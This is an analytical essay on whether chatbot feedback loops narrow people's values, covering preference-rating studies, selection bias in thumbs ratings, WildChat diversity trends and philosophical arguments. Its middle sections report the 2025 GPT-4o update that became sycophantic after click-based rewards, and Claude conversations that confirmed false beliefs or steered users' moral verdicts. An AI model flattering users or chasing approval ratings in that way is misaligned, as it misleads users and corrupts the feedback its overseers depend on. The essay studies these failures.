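Some studies from 2026 found ways to limit the convergence. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), AI users rewarded for originality produced more varied writing than AI users rewarded for technical quality. The originality group still used the AI but copied less of its text. This result comes closest to a counterexample, but even that group wrote less varied texts than people without AI, and its texts scored somewhat lower on technical quality. Ordinary users who click a thumbs-up get no reward for originality.

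*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that variety across a population fell as more of its members used the same AI agent. It fell less when the agents differed from one another and when people worked with them in smaller steps. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (2026) recommends that people develop their ideas themselves, in their native language, and use AI only to refine them. None of these results shows AI making a group more varied than it would have been without AI, but they suggest that how much variety is lost depends on how people use it.

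### Steering people's preference judgements

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) is the study most directly relevant to the choices recorded in preference data. The researchers changed how people compared two options and then trained an algorithm on the comparisons. A "preference model" here is the rule that a learning algorithm assumes people follow when they choose, not a chatbot's opinions.

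Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. In the paper's examples, each move costs a point, a coin earns one, and reaching the destination earns 50. People then watched pairs of short clips and picked the better path. An algorithm could assume either of two rules:

- **Partial return:** people prefer the clip in which the vehicle collects more points.
- **Regret:** people prefer the clip in which the vehicle's decisions fall less far short of the best possible ones.

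Suppose clip A shows three moves away from the destination that collect two coins, and clip B shows three moves towards it that collect none. A scores −1 and B scores −3. Under the logistic formula that Bradley-Terry uses, someone who compares the points scored in each clip picks A 88% of the time. But A's detour lowers the final score by four points, so someone who compares the quality of the decisions picks B 98% of the time. Both people want the vehicle to finish with as many points as possible. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule for their choices will infer the wrong goal.

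Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people follow the rule that the algorithm assumes, whereas the usual remedy is to find a rule that describes people better. In each experiment, they steered some people towards one of the rules and compared them with a control group.

| What the team changed | People per group | Moved towards partial return? | Moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's score under the rule | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
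| Taught people the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule, then switched to another game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear change |

Showing participants the scores worked even though nobody told them to use the scores. This is impractical outside an experiment, because a company that already knew the right scores wouldn't need raters. Rewording the question is much easier. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

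Rewording a question can also have an unintended effect. In a further test with ten people per group, the game included tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. One question was written to promote a third rule, based on the vehicle's expected end position. It had no clear effect on people's use of that rule but moved them significantly towards regret.

The team then trained reward functions, the game's equivalent of a reward model, on each group's choices. In most comparisons, the algorithm learned to play well more often from the steered groups' choices than from the control group's. One exception was the group taught to count points in the original game, whose choices led to worse results. So changing how people judge can change what a machine learns from them, even when the only difference is a few words in the question.

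The study can't show that people's values drift, because the game fixed what counted as good and participants' goals never changed. It shows that choices can change while values stay the same, which is one of the two possibilities in link 4. The influence was also deliberate and meant to help the algorithm learn what people wanted. It came from an interface and a lesson rather than from months of reading a chatbot's answers.

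The results of the smaller experiments are fragile. Nine or ten people made about 50 choices each, and the tests treated every choice as a separate observation, so one unusual participant could affect dozens of data points. The difference between the two rules also matters less for today's chatbots than for the game, because raters usually judge a single reply, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most of the difference then disappears. It would return if raters compared whole conversations.

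The wording of a question could easily affect companies' feedback data too. Suppose a company asks raters which condolence message is "more appropriate", instead of which one they would want to receive. A believer might pick the secular message as the safer choice for a stranger, although she would want the religious one herself. If 40% of raters wanted the religious message but half of them chose this way, only 20% would pick it, even if no chatbot had influenced anyone.

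Raters may also try to influence the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their judgements because they knew that an AI would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. A religious rater who knew that a model would learn from their choices might pick the religious reply every time, even when it was clumsy.

Other experiments have used an AI's answers to influence people's judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. They changed it 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The AI was biased, and working with it made participants' judgements more biased. But this task had a correct answer, so deferring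 to a machine may have been reasonable. People might defer less on how to console someone.

The direction in which users move depends on what the AI shows them. In one experiment in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction with generative artificial intelligence*, about 190 people chose personality traits for men and women after seeing descriptions by ChatGPT. Descriptions that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and descriptions that went against them reversed the bias. A model that often showed people minority views could presumably make their choices more varied in the same way.

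### What months of use and a second round of training would add

Most of these experiments lasted one session, and none completed the feedback loop. That would require training a model on the judgements it had influenced, giving the new model to people and measuring their judgements again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a model on altered judgements but did not give it to their participants.

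Short experiments are still relevant to user feedback because people usually rate an answer within moments of reading it, when even an influence that wore off overnight would still be present. Suppose that the strength of people's wish for a religious reply follows a bell curve, and that using the chatbot lowers it by 0.2 standard deviations for everyone, about the size of the opinion effect in the social media experiment. The share preferring the religious reply would fall from 40% to about 33%, and the gap between the two replies' scores would rise from 0.41 to about 0.7.

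The longer-term effect depends on whether the shifts add up. If people return to their own views between sessions, the share in the clicks stays near 33%, and a company could recover the true 40% by surveying people who hadn't just used the chatbot. If each month of use adds another shift of 0.2, the share falls to about 26% after two months and 20% after three, and a survey would show the same decline. People's values narrow along with the data, as they do in the lock-in model, only in this second case.

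A direct test would assign people for several months to one of two chatbots that differ in how often they give religious replies. Before, during and some weeks after that period, participants would choose between religious and secular messages that neither chatbot had written. The researchers would then train a new model on each group's clicks and repeat the process. To reliably detect a fall from 40% to 35% in the share of participants choosing religious messages, they would need about 1,500 people in each group, plus extra to allow for dropouts. A study of that size is expensive for a university, but small for a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

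## Ratings, conversation logs and one failed update in deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots have much larger records than any experiment produces: ratings, conversation logs and the results of their own tests. They come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes, over months rather than minutes. But nobody assigned them to a model at random, so it is harder to tell what caused a change. Only a few such records are public.

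### Who clicks on the thumbs

Most replies never get a rating. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's developers. A random sample of 372 regular users sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 replies, or 0.6%. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, each with one user, so at least about two-thirds of the developers rated nothing.

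The developers revealed more in their messages than in their clicks. An automated sentiment check labelled about 7% of messages negative and 1% positive, a combined share 13 times that of replies that got a click. The labels matched human judgements about 75% of the time. Nam and colleagues suggest that complaints outnumber praise because developers often have to object to get a better answer but don't need to respond to one that worked.

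Even at a 0.6% response rate, a chatbot that gave a hundred million replies would collect 600,000 ratings. But those ratings can mislead if the people who rate differ from those who don't, a problem called selection bias. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system, described in an earlier filing on the method, where 34% of ratings were positive although the true success rate was 83%. To produce that gap, dissatisfied users would have to be more than nine times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. The ratings alone can't reveal this bias, because a system that really fails two-thirds of its users would also get 34% positive ratings if everyone were equally likely to rate.

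A company can correct some of this bias by reweighting the ratings. Suppose that 900,000 of a chatbot's conversations are about code and 100,000 are about personal troubles. Users rate 4,500 of the coding conversations, 90% of them favourably, and 5,000 of the personal ones, 60% favourably. Overall, 74% of the ratings are favourable, because more than half of them come from the personal conversations, which are only a tenth of the total. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations raises the estimate to 87%.

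This works if the people who rate conversations on a topic are like those who don't. Morandi and Viswanathan relax that condition by giving their statistical model rough advance information about how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. In their tests, the corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the plain average. Their other versions, which lacked the advance information, were off by 22 to 33 points.

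These tests used simulated clicks and treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, so they show that the method works when the bias takes roughly the assumed form. Morandi and Viswanathan say a company can get the advance information from its own feedback records. But the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on how good the answers are as well as on who clicks. A survey of randomly chosen users would be a safer source.

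Reweighting by topic also misses differences in values between people who ask the same thing. Suppose that 60% of the users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" are secular and 40% are believers, and nearly all get the secular reply. If secular users rate 1% of replies and believers rate only 0.2%, because they mostly give up and talk to someone else, believers supply about 12% of the ratings. Reweighting by topic doesn't change that share, because all these messages belong to one topic.

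Users can explain in a comment during a conversation what was wrong with an answer, which they can't do with a click. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise answers that real users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem 70% of the time without seeing the complaint and 89% of the time when it saw it. For the smaller model, the rate rose from 26% to 53%. These exact rates are uncertain because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check.

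The team also looked at cases where only the revision that used the complaint solved the problem. A strong AI judge comparing the two revisions picked the correct one in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A company that replaced user feedback with AI raters could therefore lose information, and the raters would not detect the loss.

Before running this test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. Their filter kept only 48% of the complaints. This makes sense for correcting errors, and the team notes that the rest may be useful for personalisation. But the filter would presumably also remove a mourner's request for a prayer. A company that trained one shared model on the filtered comments would learn about the model's mistakes but very little about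 how its users' values differ.

### What Claude users approved of

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude includes 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these, 79.8% got a thumbs-up. Using an AI classifier, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that a conversation might undermine a person's judgement in one of three ways:

- **Distorted beliefs:** Claude confirms something false, for example that the user's neighbours are spying on them.
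- **Distorted value judgements:** the user asks Claude who is in the right, or whether they are a good person, and adopts its verdict.
- **Distorted actions:** the user lets Claude make a personal decision, or sends a partner a message that Claude wrote word for word.

In all three categories, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average. Such conversations are a small minority, and the most common severe type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in Claude's general traffic.

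The results differ when the conversation contains signs that harm occurred. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average where Claude had distorted someone's value judgements or actions. The definition partly explains these low ratings, because the classifier identified distorted actions by looking for users who regretted following Claude's lead. Most regret probably comes after the conversation and never reaches the company, since people rarely return to an old conversation to change a thumbs-up.

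Timing may explain some of the difference in approval. The overall share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and risky conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025. The study compares risky conversations with the average for the whole period, so they have an advantage simply because more of them are recent. The monthly figures imply an advantage of about one percentage point if risky conversations became twice as common after May, and about three points if all of them came after May. Comparing conversations within the same month would remove this effect.

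Sharma and colleagues add several caveats. People who rate conversations are self-selected and may do so mainly after very good or very bad experiences. A rating covers the whole conversation, so it can't show which reply the user liked, or how they would have rated a more careful one. The rise in risky conversations may reflect changes in who gives feedback. As models get better at routine work, for instance, complaints about failed code may make up less of the data and personal conversations more. Some users may also want someone else to decide for them.

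In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues compare each subject's monthly share of conversations with how often those conversations were risky. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and 0.90 for philosophy, ethics and spirituality, but −0.92 for software development. These correlations may only reflect trends over time, rather than people seeking out risky conversations. If risk rose in most subjects, the correlation would be positive for subjects whose share of conversations grew and negative for those whose share shrank, as software development's did. Sharma and colleagues also say they can't rule out such explanations.

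Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't automatically determine what a model learns. The team tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented conversations designed to draw out replies that undermine the user's judgement, and the reward model chose among them. Choosing from more replies barely changed how common harmful ones were. So this reward model did not show the users' apparent preference for such replies, but it offered no real protection against them either. The team's grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference.

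Value judgements are the category that matters most for narrowing. If ratings reward a chatbot for telling people who is right, more people will get their moral verdicts from the same source. Their values are more likely to converge if the chatbot applies one standard to everyone than if it sides with whoever is asking. In the risky conversations about beliefs, the most common problem was that Claude agreed with the user.

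### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the clearest public case of user ratings affecting a widely used model. Soon after the withdrawal, the company published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, published on 2 May 2025, explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

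The formula for the trained model shows how an extra reward can make flattery more common than candour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts out giving candid and flattering replies equally often, β is 0.1, and the existing rewards favour candour by 0.2. Training then leaves 12% of replies flattering. If clicks add a reward of 0.3 for flattery, the figure becomes 73%.

Before release, the automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to test, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

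OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

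User feedback therefore helped both cause and expose the problem. The A/B test could show whether people liked an answer, but not whether it was too flattering. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and says it will block a release because of testers' concerns even if the A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities, since one default "can't capture every preference".

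It is unknown how much of the problem came from the clicks. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the flattery disappeared. The company says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### One manner, many opinions

The GPT-4o update made the model's manner uniform, but it does not prove that feedback makes everyone's views alike. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with a believer who says that her mother is in heaven and with an atheist who says that death is the end. Each hears their own opinion repeated, so the two have no reason to move closer together.

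People's opinions may even move apart. Suppose half the public is at 2 on a five-point scale and the other half at 4. If a flattering chatbot pushes everyone half a point further in the direction they already lean, the groups end up at 1.5 and 4.5. The average opinion is unchanged, but the gap between the groups has grown from 2 points to 3.

The update therefore supports one part of the feedback argument, that a signal pooled from many users can change one model for all of them at once, within days, in a way its maker did not intend. Nobody has reported measuring whether users' opinions converged, and OpenAI stopped after one round, so the update doesn't show either convergence or repeated narrowing.

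The update did narrow the model's own values in one respect. Some people want a chatbot to tell them when they are wrong, while others mainly want support, and the updated model gave both groups support. A sycophantic model also has nothing to agree with when a user expresses no opinion. If someone writes only "I'm struggling with a loss", the model gives its usual reply, which is probably secular.

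### A year of ChatGPT logs

Qiu and colleagues tested their lock-in model by looking for convergence in what people said to a chatbot over time. They used WildChat, which records a year of conversations on a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. It contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. The team removed 97,809 conversations that began almost identically to many others, since most of these seemed to come from automated programs.

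A small language model listed the concepts that each conversation mentioned or implied, such as "climate change" or "world cup", about 5.4 million in total. Software then arranged them in a tree, grouping specific concepts under broader ones. For the main analysis, another model selected the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Qiu and colleagues measured how widely users' concepts were spread across this tree. For any two concepts, let s be the share of the tree that lies in the smallest branch containing both. Two unrelated concepts meet only at the trunk, so s is 1, while closely related ones share a tiny branch. The score is

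diversity = 1 − log(average of 1/s) / log(number of concepts in the tree)

The measure is 1 if no concepts are related and 0 if they are all identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch containing a thousandth of the tree.

Because the formula averages 1/s, exact repeats lower the score sharply. If 99% of pairs in that tree were completely unrelated and 1% were the same concept twice, the score would fall from 1 to 0.33. An election or a popular school assignment could therefore lower it by making many people mention the same thing. The score also measures subjects, not opinions, so two users who disagree about abortion count the same as two who agree.

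Qiu and colleagues first tested whether diversity fell over the year. The diversity of value-related concepts fell with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, diversity fell with both models, but for GPT-3.5 it rose once the team removed the apparently automated conversations. They considered whether people had started using the two models for different tasks, but doubted that this could explain such a large difference on value-related subjects.

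Next they used a method called a regression kink design to test whether new versions of a model changed the trend. It fits one curve to the data from before the website switched versions and another to the data from after, then tests whether the slope changes at the switch. Suppose diversity was falling by one point a month before the switch and by two points a month after it. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, would bend the curve slowly, so a sharp bend on that date suggests the new version caused it.

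| Test | Main measure (value-related concepts) | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Down | Mostly down |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 | Up | Mixed |
| Bend at the switch to GPT-3.5's June 2023 version | Down | Broadly the same |
| Bend at the switch to GPT-3.5's January 2024 version | Down | Mixed |
| Bend at the switch to GPT-4's January 2024 version | Down | Broadly the same |
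| Change in heavy users after each new version | Down, but not statistically significant | All down, two of five significant |

The downward bends at all three switches are the study's best evidence. Still, a new version can change what people write even if it learned nothing from earlier users. If it refused more political questions or became better at code, for example, people would change what they asked. Sudden news can also change what people write, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that influences tied to particular dates may affect the method. The result would be more convincing if the same test found no bends on dates when the website did not change versions.

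The last row of the table covers the most active 1% of users. The team followed the same people over time to check whether the bends arose only because different people had joined the site. The analysis also allowed for language, date, conversation length and how long each person had been using the site. On the main measure, diversity fell after new versions, but chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 7% of the time. All six measures showed a decline, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the measures overlap heavily and describe many of the same people.

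Even if new versions do narrow what users talk about, the study can't show that a feedback loop caused it. OpenAI may never have trained on WildChat's conversations, so Qiu and colleagues assume that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT users in general and that each new version had learned from recent human data. The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the study also date from 2023 and early 2024, and several generations have since replaced them. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence "early-stage" and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

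They suggest that companies with their own chatbots could get better evidence by assigning users at random. An A/B test of a new version would be enough if it ran for several months and measured what people say about moral, political and religious questions as well as whether they like the answers. The news and the school year would affect both groups equally.

### Published writing since ChatGPT

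The loop may also run through published texts, because companies train their next base models on writing from the internet. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) examined more than 880,000 texts, mostly Reddit stories, local news articles from the US site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers. They scored each text for writing complexity and tracked how much the scores varied from month to month.

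Variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the details make ChatGPT's role less certain. Abstracts had been growing more alike since at least 2018, and the decline sped up after the release. In local news, variation dropped abruptly at the time of the release, which is surprisingly fast if reporters gradually adopting a new tool caused it.

Sourati and colleagues also used a detector to estimate how much text was AI-written, and tested whether that amount predicted later changes in variation. It did for Reddit and for the abstracts, but not for news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used up to 20 earlier months to predict each month in a series of only 83, and 58 of those months came before ChatGPT existed. The news series was even shorter, so finding no link there is weak evidence that AI had no effect.

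An experiment gives firmer evidence about style. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, following neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. Where variation in complexity fell significantly, it fell by 21–50%. There were exceptions; for example, abstracts became more varied in complexity when Llama corrected their grammar.

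The rewritten texts mostly kept their meaning. Across all the kinds of text rewritten, including essays and political speeches, 87% of similarity scores between original and rewrite were above 0.95. Such scores can miss a small change that reverses a claim. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the study, reports that language models are making styles more similar "without changing the overall meaning". The evidence about meaning comes from the rewriting experiment, which used models that are now old. The trends in published texts concern only style, so they don't show whether people's ideas have converged.

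Rewriting also removed clues about the author. The team trained classifiers to predict people's characteristics from their original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average. For political party, the classifiers lost about two-fifths of their advantage over random guessing and misclassified Republicans as Democrats more often. Some of the lost accuracy may be because the classifiers were not trained on AI-edited text.

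Some clues about writers' values survived rewriting. People who scored high on purity, a concern with what is sacred or degrading, used more religious words, and this link was as strong after rewriting as before. A weaker link between religious words and concern for fairness disappeared. A believer who asks a chatbot to polish a message about her loss may therefore keep her references to God but lose subtler signs of her background. Those signs matter for training because a reward model can serve a minority better when the prompt contains clues about who is writing.

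Meaning may be more likely to change when people leave most of the writing to the model. Perlo's NBC News article *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds* describes research in which people who relied heavily on language models gave answers that differed markedly in meaning from those of people who used them little or not at all.

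## Philosophical arguments about when narrower values are a loss

Opinion on slavery narrowed greatly over the nineteenth century, and hardly anyone wants the old range of views back. So even if chatbots were proven to be narrowing people's values, it would not follow that anyone was worse off. Philosophers have given several reasons why narrower values might be a loss, and these reasons depend on different facts.

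Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her mother is 84, has started to fall and can't live alone much longer, and asks what she should do. The chatbot usually advises people in her position to protect their own health and job, compare paid carers and care homes, and not feel guilty. Many people would find that sensible, but others believe a daughter ought to take her mother in, and would rather have advice on how to manage it. Suppose also that 40 in 100 families would take the parent in without chatbots, and that after some years of this advice far fewer do.

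### Mill's experiments in living

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that people need "different experiments of living" for much the same reason that they need different opinions. Nobody knows enough to say in advance which ways of life are good, so people have to try them where others can see the results. He gave three reasons not to follow a custom merely because it is the custom, and all of them apply to a chatbot's default advice:

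- The experience behind the advice may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. Perhaps care homes make old people lonelier than anyone realises.
- The advice may be right for most people and wrong for her. Mill pointed out that a man can't get boots that fit unless someone makes them to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and thought a life was harder to fit than a boot.
- Even good advice that suits her does nothing for her judgement if she simply follows it. Mill thought that judgement and moral preference, like muscles, grow only with use, and that people use them only when they choose.

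People can still find out what works even when their choices have narrowed a lot. If a million families decide whether to take in a parent and only 1% do, that is still 10,000 families, enough to estimate, to within about one percentage point, what share of those parents are content. But these families would be unusual, with strong convictions or a spare bedroom, so their results wouldn't show how the arrangement would suit everyone else.

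Poor fit does harm much sooner, because every family that would have been happier living together loses something as soon as it follows the wrong advice. But a chatbot, unlike Victorian custom, can ask about the house, the job and the mother's wishes. Mill's point about judgement doesn't depend on variety, since people who each obeyed a different adviser would exercise their judgement no more than if they all obeyed the same one.

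Mill also limited his argument to things that "do not primarily concern others", and caring for a parent concerns the parent. His case for variety therefore covers only care arrangements that do not injure the parent.

### When convergence is progress

If some ways of treating old people really are better than others, we might expect people to settle on them. Moral realists, who think that moral questions have answers independent of anyone's opinion, have a particular reason to expect this. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will come to agree about what is good, cites World Values Survey findings that values become more secular-rational and self-expressive as societies industrialise and then move on to knowledge work. In the five-country survey, chatbots' English answers also leaned secular-rational and self-expressive. An optimist could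 say that the models are slightly ahead of a change in values that is already happening among people.

The essay finds the case for this kind of optimism weak. People judge the past by the values that history happened to give them, so history is bound to look like an improvement. The philosopher William MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. Values may also converge because they suit an industrial economy, or because people benefit from conforming. For example, in 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

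Moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The correct moral view might seem alien to most people, and they might learn it without acting on it. If there are no moral facts, there is less reason to expect people to agree.

Mill accepted unity of opinion if it came from "the fullest and freest comparison of opposite opinions". In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) give a reason why it matters how people reach agreement: agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it by different lines of reasoning or from different information. If nurses in Manila, social workers in Stockholm and grandmothers in Naples all concluded from their own experience that frail parents do best near their family but not in the same house, their agreement would be useful evidence. Agreement among a million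 people who concluded it after reading the same chatbot's answers would add very little evidence.

So the argument from experiments in living depends on whether families still try enough different arrangements for parent care and hear how they went. It also depends on whether the people who changed their minds had compared the alternatives or had only ever heard one recommended.

### What a company loses when it drops disagreement

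Fazelpour and Fleisher call it "perspectival homogenization" when a step in building an AI system suppresses relevant disagreement without good reason. Unlike monoculture, it can affect a single system even if every other system is different. Suppose one company takes majority votes among raters in Manila and another among raters in Stockholm. Their chatbots might give opposite advice about the mother even though both companies discarded their minority's views, so differences between chatbots don't show that dissenting views were considered.

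They collect four reasons to think that disagreement helps people get things right, on factual questions as well as matters of taste:

- **Different knowledge.** People from different backgrounds know different things. When they expect to differ, they also prepare better and share more of what they know.
- **Experience of being on the wrong end.** People who have worked together to understand and resist their group's poor treatment may notice what others miss. Fazelpour and Fleisher stress that belonging to the group isn't enough by itself, and that outsiders can sometimes gain the same understanding.
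- **Argument.** People who disagree have to give reasons, and they look harder for evidence and for holes in the other side's case.
- **A warning about confidence.** If well-informed people disagree, everyone has some reason to be less sure.

A low-paid home carer might know, for instance, that "arrange some respite care" is useless advice in a district that has none. If raters who thought the answer sounded kind outvote her, the chatbot keeps making a factual mistake.

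Ordinary preference data captures only part of this benefit. Raters usually work alone, without having to defend their judgments to one another, and the company collects their ratings but not their reasons. More varied raters would add knowledge, but they still wouldn't debate the answers. Fazelpour and Fleisher also acknowledge that discussion among unlike people causes friction, and that diversity may add little to routine tasks. A company could test how much diversity helps here by having care workers and families from several backgrounds review the same answers, then counting the mistakes that only some of them caught.

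### Who gets to choose the default

Even if the usual advice were best for most families, someone who believes children have a duty to take in their parents could still ask what gave a company the right to decide.

The American political philosopher John Rawls argued that reasonable people who think freely will go on disagreeing about how to live. A state should therefore build its basic institutions on principles that people with different outlooks can each accept for their own reasons, rather than on one group's idea of a good life. He called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) argues that technical systems are now part of society's basic structure and that AI increasingly shapes them. Where it does, the AI must also meet a standard of public justification.

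This standard surely applies to a program that decides who gets a care allowance, but it isn't obvious that it applies to a chatbot giving family advice. A chatbot that the daughter chose to open is more like an advice columnist, and nobody expects columnists to be neutral. The comparison gets weaker if the columnist has hundreds of millions of readers and all the rival columnists give the same advice. How far the legitimacy argument applies therefore depends on how similar different companies' chatbots are on this question and how easily people can get advice elsewhere. Testing that similarity would require asking many models about the mother, because their shared metaphors about time don't show whether they give the same family advice.

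Even where the standard applies, it doesn't require the chatbot to match each person's values. A court treats people equally by giving them the same procedure, even though half of them dislike the verdict. A chatbot could likewise ask every user what her mother wants, what her family expects and what she can manage, and then set out the options. Rawls suggested that people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who didn't know whether she would be the dutiful daughter, the exhausted one or the mother would probably prefer a chatbot that asks first.

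I find no neutral version of the list of options, though.

A daughter raised to see taking her mother in as a duty might well object to a list that puts it beside three alternatives, because the list already treats it as optional. Rawls accepted that states face a similar problem. They can aim to be neutral between outlooks, but their institutions will still make some outlooks easier to keep up than others. A company can find out whether people who dislike the result would still accept the procedure as fair, but preference comparisons don't show this.

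### Wants that the chatbot helped to form

Suppose the company does ask, and the daughter says she is happy with the advice. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to question whether a society does well just because people get what they want, since they may have stopped wanting what they couldn't have. Writing about poverty, the economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to going without. He and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed looking at what people can actually do and be, such as living in good health, as well as at how satisfied they are.

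Recent work applies this to AI. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a company that measures only whether its system satisfies people's expressed preferences can't tell whether the system is respecting their agency or shaping what they want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that the more a system influences people's preferences, the more evidence besides those preferences its makers need before they can say that people are better off. If the daughter has read a year of advice about setting boundaries, her thumbs-up is weak evidence that the advice served her well.

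But her earlier wishes had social causes too. She may have felt bound to take her mother in because all her aunts had done so and nobody had ever mentioned an alternative. Sen and Nussbaum were often concerned with women who had got used to having less, and she could easily be one of them. The chatbot may have freed her from an adaptive preference instead of giving her one. A social cause can't be enough to disqualify a want, because all wants have social causes.

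So the origin of a want can't settle the matter, and many philosophers ask instead whether the person would endorse it on reflection, knowing how she came by it. A company could tell the daughter that its chatbot tends to recommend paid care, show her accounts by families who chose differently, and ask her again a few weeks later. Another clue, from Elster, is that wants that have adapted to a lack of options tend to change back when the options return, whereas wants that come from experience usually last. If she had looked after her mother at home for a year and still preferred paid care, her preference probably wouldn't be an adaptation to a lack of options.

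One problem with reflection is that the daughter may do it with the same chatbot. Another, according to *Convergence and Compromise*, is that people who reflect in different ways can reach very different views without making any factual mistake, and many would find their more reflective selves alien. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* therefore calls for reversibility and independent measures of well-being as well as reflective endorsement. Here, those measures would include the daughter's sleep and income and, most importantly, the mother's falls and loneliness, which the daughter's endorsement reveals very little about.

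The argument holds only if chatbots change what people want, and most experiments on that have lasted a single session. It also matters whether any change lasts once people know about the influence and have a real choice again.

### Errors that everyone shares

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may cool and set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical blog post, quotes his phrase "early plasticity, later rigidity" for the pattern he sees in history. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) takes its definition of global value lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it, though their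 values can still change within that set.

According to the essay, moral views may improve partly because each generation grows up without fully inheriting its elders' opinions. Once people can design the minds that come after them, they could remove that source of change by giving those minds the norms of the time. The essay is about far more advanced AI, but this argument is especially relevant to chatbots because companies already choose much of what a chatbot values, and a model trained on its predecessor's answers doesn't start afresh as a child does.

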